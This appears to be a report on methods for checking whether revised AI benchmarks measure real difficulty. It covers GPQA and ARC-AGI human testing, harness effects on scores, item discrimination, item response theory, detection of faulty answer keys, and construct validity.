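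Each expert should answer only one version of each question, because people remember the first version they saw. Half of the experts can take the original version of the odd-numbered questions and the revised version of the even-numbered ones, while the other half do the reverse. Small samples are also a problem. With 200 independent answers to each version, a three-point fall has a margin of error of about five points.

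The writing process for GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions that David Rein and colleagues described in 2023, included testing by experts. A specialist who had a doctorate or was working towards one wrote a question, and a second specialist in the same field answered it and suggested changes. The writer revised the question, and a third specialist answered the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried it with full access to the web.

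The specialists got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. The non-specialists got 34%, despite spending an average of more than half an hour on each question. This gap is strong evidence that the questions require specialist knowledge that a web search can't easily replace. The specialists' 65% score is weaker evidence that the answer keys are right, since a specialist who disagrees with the key may be correct.

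GPQA Diamond, the subset companies usually quote, favours questions that specialists got right and most non-specialists got wrong. This makes the answer keys more reliable, but it also exaggerates the gap between the two groups, just as selecting questions a model failed exaggerates how badly it does. Leading models now score well above 90% on this subset, so the human scores aren't an upper limit.

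### Making human success a condition

The ARC-AGI benchmarks include only tasks that people have solved. In an ARC-AGI-2 task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate tasks on 407 people and required at least two of them to solve each task in the evaluation sets. The testers' jobs and their experience with mathematics, programming or puzzles weren't clearly related to their results, which suggests that the tasks don't depend on specialist knowledge.

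OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on the first version of the benchmark and 3.0% on this one. Because people had solved every task, broken tasks couldn't be the main cause of the low score. Scores soon rose, however, and *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmarks, lists 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

Even if people can solve 100% of the tasks, a typical person may not score 100%. The testers solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. Whether a task qualifies also depends on how many people try it, which varied from two to ten. If each person has a 20% chance of solving a task, there is a 62% chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it, so a task that most people fail can qualify.

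The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish every level on their first attempt. If they didn't, the game went back to its developer, who looked for unclear rules by checking where people gave up and watching recordings of their play. The foundation thus used people's failures to find faulty games, whereas most revision loops use a model's failures to find hard questions. It also ran a program that presses buttons at random, and required that the program not beat any level after the first within a million steps.

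To score a model on a level, the foundation takes the median number of actions among people who finished the level, divides it by the number the model took, and squares the result. If the median is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

At launch, the best model scored 0.50%, and the foundation contrasted such scores with the 100% of games that people could solve. But the 100% counts games that at least two of ten people finished, while the models' score also penalises wasted actions. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games by the models' measure.

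### The same games with a different setup

To play a game, a model needs software that describes the game to it, passes on its moves, and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two setups. The standard one is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses the history when it gets long. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

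| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The later GPT-6.2 Astra has a similar gap. It scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The games and the model were the same in both setups, so the gap of about 30 points comes from how the software handles the model's memory, not from an inability to work out the rules.

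OpenAI's article describes the problem for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out much of the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. This would also explain why extra effort helps GPT-6 Astra a lot with the standard setup and hardly at all with the adapted one.

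The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is half right ("harness" is the usual name for such software). With the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same games, so the newer model is far better even without a change in software. But comparing 7.8% with 99.9% would also credit the model with the software's effect.

The specification determines which score is more useful. ARC Prize believes that a truly general AI should manage with its own notes, and a shared setup makes it easier to compare companies. For comparisons with people, the adapted setup seems fairer, because a human player doesn't forget a plan after every move. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

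Software can also help a model too much, so that a high score partly measures the skill of the people who wrote the software. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers at Duke University built while looking at three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another game the score was 0.0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that the model could read the games well enough, but that a strategy people designed for a few games did not carry over to others.

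### When people succeed and models fail

When people answer a question that a model fails, the model may still have the skill being tested, as the memory problem shows. People and models differ in many other ways, and any of those differences can make a question hard for models.

For example, benchmark makers could print the numbers in the bakery problem as large digits drawn with rows of asterisks. People would read "14" and "12" at a glance, but a model that reads text receives the digits as a long string of symbols and might misread them. Experts' scores would hardly change and models' scores might fall by 30 points, even though the arithmetic would be the same. If makers keep only the questions that people solve and models fail, they will keep questions like this one along with those that reveal real gaps in reasoning.

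The makers can test for this by asking the model which numbers the asterisks show, without asking it to calculate anything. If it can't read them, they should give it the numbers in ordinary type and see whether it then solves the problem. If it reads them correctly but still gets the number of bags wrong, they have better evidence of a problem with its arithmetic.

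## Reading results across many models and accounting for the fall in scores

Control versions and human scores help explain why a model fails a question. Comparing results from many models provides another check. If a revision requires more of the intended skill, models that are strong on the rest of the test should answer the revised question correctly more often than weak ones. If strong models fail it at least as often as weak ones, the makers should look for a fault in the question.

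### Measuring discrimination

Test designers measure discrimination with a correlation. For each model, they take its mark on one question (1 or 0) and its score on all the other questions, called the rest score. The question's discrimination is the correlation between these two numbers across models. For marks of 1 and 0, it equals

(average rest score of models that pass − average rest score of models that fail) ÷ s × √(p(1 − p))

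Here s is the standard deviation of the rest scores and p is the share of models that pass.

In this invented example, six models answer the bakery problem from the start of the report. The correct answer is 21. The last three columns give each model's mark under three different answer keys.

| Model | Score on 50 other questions | Answer | Key 21 | Key 168 | Key 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
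| B | 40 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 35 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 25 | 168 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 112 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 15 | 168 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Discrimination | | | 0.93 | −0.65 | Undefined |

With the correct key, models that pass the question average 40 on the other questions, and models that fail it average 20. The standard deviation of these scores is 10.8 and half the models pass, so the discrimination is 20 ÷ 10.8 × 0.5, or 0.93.

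If the question's author had multiplied 14 by 12, forgotten to divide, and stored 168 as the answer, the three strong models would lose their marks. D and F would each gain one by making the same mistake, so the discrimination would become negative.

If the author stored 20 as the key instead, every model fails. The question's discrimination then can't be measured, because there are no passing models to average. The marks would be the same if the key were right and the question were too hard for all six models, so the only way to tell the two cases apart is to check the key.

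A question that nearly every test-taker fails tends to have low discrimination, as *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) points out for school exercises. Low discrimination is therefore weak evidence that a very hard question is faulty. The question may start to separate stronger models from weaker ones once some of them can solve it.

Questions that every model solves don't discriminate between models either, although the models' written solutions may still differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had a judge model compare pairs of correct solutions to such questions, then used the comparisons to predict the models' performance on harder ones. The squared error was about a fifth of the error from assigning every model the average ability of earlier models. But the method couldn't reliably estimate the ability of the first reasoning models of early 2025.

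Benchmark makers can't yet estimate how well a question discriminates by asking a model to read it. In *FoundationalASSIST*, models were asked which questions separated students better, and the best model was right 46.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The models may have treated harder questions as always more discriminating. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested 42 models on reading questions with known results from human test-takers, and the models' direct predictions of discrimination were also unreliable.

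### Item response theory

A rest score counts an easy question and a hard one equally. Item response theory instead estimates the models' abilities and the questions' properties together, from the same grid of marks. Its two-parameter formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- **P** is the probability that a particular model answers a particular question correctly.
- **θ** (theta) is the model's ability. The scale has no natural zero, so researchers often set the average ability to 0.
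- **b** is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of success.
- **a** is the question's discrimination, which determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.
- **exp** is the exponential function.

The table applies the formula to four questions with a difficulty of 1.

| Discrimination (a) | Weak model (θ = 0) | Middling model (θ = 1) | Strong model (θ = 2) |
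|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 73% | 50% | 27% |

The last row has the pattern of the bakery problem with 168 as its key.

If a question's slope a is close to zero, its difficulty b means very little. Some programs fit a(θ − b) as a straight line with slope a and constant −ab, then divide to get b. Suppose the constant is 0.5. A slope of 0.05 gives a difficulty of −10, a slope of 0.01 gives −50, and a slope of −0.01 gives +50. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single question like this can dominate an average. Makers who want to claim that a revision raised average difficulty should first look for questions with slopes near zero.

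The same paper found that, among MMLU's subjects, college mathematics, abstract algebra and high-school mathematics had the lowest average discrimination, while high-school politics and psychology were among the highest. The mathematics questions were relatively hard for the models but separated them less well. They may still be good questions, because the formula gives each model a single ability score that mostly reflects MMLU's many other subjects, and a model can be good at algebra without being good at those.

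A simpler version of the formula gives every question the same slope. Sun and colleagues, who rewrote questions to fill gaps in difficulty, used it to place each rewrite on the same scale as the original benchmark. They kept the models' estimated abilities fixed, tested the models repeatedly on the new question, and found the value of b that best fitted the results. This is a good way to measure how much harder a rewrite is, but a wrong answer key also produces a high b, and a formula with a fixed slope can't show that the strong models did no better than the weak ones. Sun and colleagues therefore had a model check the answers and people review the final questions.

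### Low discrimination in GPQA Diamond

A benchmark can have low average discrimination and still be useful for comparing the best models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, analysed 12 models' answers to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. They added two parameters to the formula. The guessing rate is the chance of success that even a very weak model has, and what they call feasibility is the highest chance that even a very strong model has.

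GPQA Diamond came last of the 11 on discrimination. But it came first on Fisher information, which measures how much an answer helps to pin down a model's ability. In the two-parameter formula, the information about a model of ability θ is

a² × P × (1 − P)

P × (1 − P) is largest when the model has a 50% chance of success, and almost zero when the model is nearly certain to pass or fail. Suppose a strong model has an ability of 1. A steep but easy question, with a = 2 and b = −3, gives information of 0.0013. A much flatter question at the model's level, with a = 0.5 and b = 1, gives 0.0625, nearly 50 times as much.

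GSM8K showed the opposite pattern, ranking second on discrimination and last on information. Its questions separated weak models from strong ones but provided little information about the strong ones, which could solve most of the questions.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues also selected sets of 1,000 questions in different ways and compared the resulting model rankings with one based on people's preferences. The questions with the highest discrimination gave the stronger models nearly identical scores. The questions with the most Fisher information produced a ranking much closer to people's preferences. Judging by the figures, the comparison covered seven strong models, and this ranking agreed with people's preferences on 20 of the 21 pairs, compared with only 13 for the full set of questions.

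Seven models are very few, and the estimates for single questions must be rough, because each question has four parameters fitted to only 12 answers. GPQA Diamond also ranked second to last on feasibility, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues interpret as a sign of badly designed questions. But all 12 models could fail a question because it is flawed or because it is very difficult, and the data fit both explanations equally well. Leading models now solve nearly all of GPQA Diamond, so most of its questions were evidently answerable.

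### Broken questions and discrimination in BenchBench

If a set of questions is hard because many are faulty, it should discriminate less well between stronger and weaker models. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, looked for this pattern in questions written by language models. They summarised the topics of four benchmarks, which covered computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. Six "designer" models then wrote new questions on these topics, with quotas for format and difficulty.

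A panel of at least ten models answered the questions. Automatic checks and a judge model removed questions that were ambiguous, were badly formed or had the wrong answer recorded as correct, leaving 14,893 of the 16,669 questions. The table gives the share of each designer's questions removed and the average discrimination of the remaining questions that a program could mark.

| Designer | Broken questions | Discrimination of the rest |
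|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many question sets look hard because of ambiguity or faulty answers, a problem they call "difficulty-by-corruption".

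This correlation is based on only six designers, despite the thousands of questions. If the two columns were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 19% of the time. The result also depends heavily on GPT-5-mini, which had the fewest broken questions and by far the highest discrimination. Without it, the correlation is only about −0.15.

Zheng and colleagues also published the correlation separately for three of the nine sets of questions. It is −0.56 for computer science in Chinese, −0.54 for medical questions involving images, and 0.04 for computer science in English, where two more designers took part.

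Their explanation is still plausible. Automatic checks miss some faults, and a designer that writes many broken questions probably has more undetected ones among those that pass. Two people looked for such faults in a sample of about 150 questions. Both rated 146 of the questions, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in 5 of those 146. That is too few to tell whether the designers with the most broken questions also had the most hidden flaws.

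The questions weren't very hard either, since the panel correctly answered 81% to 86% of each designer's questions. BenchBench therefore provides little evidence about benchmarks whose makers keep revising the questions until most models fail.

### Using the grid to find faulty questions

There is stronger evidence that unusual patterns of marks can help find individual faults. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. They assume that this average contains all the information in the marks about the model's ability. If so, a more able model has a better chance on every question, and models that solve one question should be more likely to solve any other. No two questions should then be negatively correlated, except by chance.

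The team averaged each question's correlations with all the others. Experts then read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, they confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 (84%).

The faults had very different causes:

- In a GSM8K problem about popsicles, the answer is $7. The scoring program accepted "$7" but not "$7.00", so it penalised models that wrote prices the way the question did.
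- In a Thai language exam, text-recognition software had misread the numeral seven as three in one of the options. Seven was the correct answer, so no option was right.
- Some of the MMLU questions came from exams with five options. Whoever cut these to four sometimes removed the correct one.

The 84% should be compared with what random checks would find. People who inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions found about 30 faulty ones, nearly all because of the scoring program, so experts who picked GSM8K questions at random would also have found many faults. But the method did lead experts to 16 faulty GSM8K questions that an earlier revision had missed.

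The method works better with more models. It also works better when the models are more varied, because related models share weaknesses. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

The method can also flag sound questions if a benchmark tests more than one skill. Suppose most questions are about algebra, a few are about geometry, and the models best at geometry are poor at algebra. The geometry questions will then correlate negatively with the rest, although nothing is wrong with them. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that negative correlations can arise this way.

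*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses the four-parameter formula to look directly for wrong answer keys. For each question, Land checks whether the marks are better explained by stronger models matching the key more often or less often. In data from 114 models on seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had faulty keys. Some of these errors had come unchanged from older datasets.

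Both methods help experts decide which keys to check first, but neither finds a wrong key that no model matches. Makers should also run them on the whole pool of questions before filtering, because removing everything that models can solve leaves few passing marks and makes the rest scores less reliable.

### A favourable case: MMLU-Pro

Harder questions can also measure better. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) removed trivial and faulty questions from MMLU, added others that need more reasoning, and increased the number of options from four to ten. Models scored lower on the revised benchmark, partly because they made fewer lucky guesses.

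Two of their findings suggest that the revision did more than make guessing harder. Models' scores varied by about 2% across 24 styles of prompt on MMLU-Pro, compared with 4% to 5% on MMLU, so they depended less on an irrelevant factor. Writing out their reasoning before answering also helped models on MMLU-Pro but not on MMLU, as we would expect if the new questions required more reasoning.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* compared how hard MMLU and MMLU-Pro were for older and newer models, and also measured the benchmarks' discrimination. It used 567 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from MMLU-Pro. Each row of the table groups questions that a similar share of models solved.

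| Share of models that solved the question | MMLU questions | MMLU discrimination | MMLU-Pro questions | MMLU-Pro discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20% to 40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40% to 60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60% to 80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

MMLU-Pro has higher discrimination in every row. The difference is statistically clear in three rows, but chance could easily explain it in the middle row, and the last row has only two MMLU questions.

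The rows also make the comparison fairer. The average discrimination over all the questions in the table is 0.23 for MMLU and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro. If MMLU-Pro had the same mix of difficulty as MMLU, its average would be about 0.33. More than half of its apparent advantage therefore arises because its questions were easier for the newer models that took them.

The remaining advantage may not be entirely due to the questions, because the two groups of models were different and a group with a wider range of ability tends to produce higher correlations. The paper acknowledges this problem and reports that the MMLU-Pro results hardly changed when the analysis was repeated with 122 models instead of 72 and with each developer left out in turn. This shows that the MMLU-Pro figures are stable, but not how the same models would have done on MMLU. Giving both sets of questions to one group of models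 would be a better test. The table also leaves out 22 MMLU-Pro questions that have no discrimination because every model got the same mark.

In both benchmarks, the questions in the top row, which fewer than a fifth of models solved, barely distinguished stronger models from weaker ones. Some may be sound questions that were too hard for nearly all the models, while others may have wrong answer keys. Benchmark makers who filter by difficulty and keep only these questions will keep the ones that separate models least.

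### Comparing scores with other tests

Every question on a test can discriminate well even if the test measures the wrong skill. Suppose a benchmark's makers put every arithmetic problem inside a long document. Models that handle long documents well will do well on all the questions, so success on each question will correlate strongly with the rest score. The makers need scores from other tests to notice the problem.

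If the revised benchmark still tests the intended skill, its scores should correlate strongly with other tests of that skill, which psychologists call convergent validity, and less strongly with tests of different skills, which they call discriminant validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends first deciding which abilities should be related in theory. According to the paper, reasoning should be related to working memory, for example, but not to social intelligence.

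Language models often don't show such neat differences. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which measured capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. Rankings on benchmarks of different capabilities often agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks of the same capability. This may be partly because larger models tend to do better on almost everything, as Kearns found. A strong correlation between a revised arithmetic test and another arithmetic test is therefore weak evidence that the revision was sound, because the revised test might correlate just as strongly with a history test.

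Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same design, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept. Makers should therefore also compare their benchmark with tests in other formats.

Benchmark scores may also reflect a different skill from the one the benchmark is meant to test. BBQ is a set of questions about social bias, but models' rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

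Their method for comparing two benchmarks question by question could also help makers compare an original benchmark with its revision. It works as follows:

1. Combine the grids of marks from the two benchmarks and hide a fifth of the cells.
2. Predict the hidden marks by giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks.
3. Predict them again by giving each model a separate ability for each benchmark.
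4. Compare the two sets of predictions.

If separate abilities give clearly better predictions than a single ability, the revision has probably changed what the questions measure. If a single ability works just as well, the result is less informative, because the revision may have kept the original skill or introduced a new one that happens to be strongest in the same models.

MMLU-Pro does reasonably well in comparisons with other tests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* divided MMLU-Pro's questions into four overlapping groups according to which models tended to solve them. The groups corresponded to kinds of thinking more than to school subjects. Scores on the group with formal, multi-step calculations correlated well with scores on both GPQA and the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, while scores on the groups about recalling facts and explaining concepts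 correlated less strongly with both. This fits the MMLU-Pro makers' aim of testing more reasoning, but GPT-5 suggested the descriptions of the groups, and the paper treats the result as exploratory.

When nearly all correlations are high, a change in them can be more informative than their size. Here are invented correlations for an arithmetic benchmark, calculated from the same models before and after a revision:

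| Other tests | Original benchmark | Revised benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Finding facts in long texts | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The revised scores now correlate more strongly with the ability to search long texts than with arithmetic. If the original benchmark was saturated, its correlations could have been low only because its scores hardly varied, but then revision should have raised both correlations. The makers should check whether the revised questions have become too long.

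### A hypothetical 30-point fall

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly before a revision and 600 afterwards. For simplicity, assume that it still fails every question it failed before. It then fails exactly 300 questions that it used to answer correctly.

The makers first raise the output limit and rerun every question whose answer hit it, and the model solves 40 of the lost questions. Experts then check the answer keys of the other 260 and find 60 faulty ones. Finally, the makers rerun the remaining 200 questions several times, and the model solves 30 of them in most of those runs.

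| Cause | Questions | Points | Questions left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lost questions | 300 | 30 | 300 |
| Output limit | 40 | 4 | 260 |
| Faulty answer keys | 60 | 6 | 200 |
| Chance failures | 30 | 3 | 170 |

The remaining 170 questions account for 17 of the 30 points, and that part of the fall may reflect real difficulty. The makers have not yet tested this, because none of the three checks would catch an obscure word or a demand that the specification rules out.

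One question can have two problems, such as an output that ran out of tokens and a faulty key. The makers count it only under the first problem they find, so that they don't subtract it twice. Checking in a different order might change the 40, 60 and 30, but not the 170, because those 170 questions have none of the three problems.

The makers should also rerun the 600 questions that the model passed, since some of those passes may have been lucky. If the model usually fails 12 of them on fresh runs, chance explains a net loss of 18 questions instead of 30, which leaves 182 to explain. Some of the 600 may also have wrong answer keys that the model matched.

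The makers can then give the 170 questions to held-out models. Suppose they use 60 models and divide them into a stronger and a weaker half by their scores on the other sound questions. If the stronger half solves 55% of the 170 and the weaker half solves 15%, the questions separate stronger models from weaker ones as expected, and the makers can go on to check whether solving them takes only the intended skill. If both halves solve about 20%, the makers should reread the questions and look for faults that the first three checks missed.
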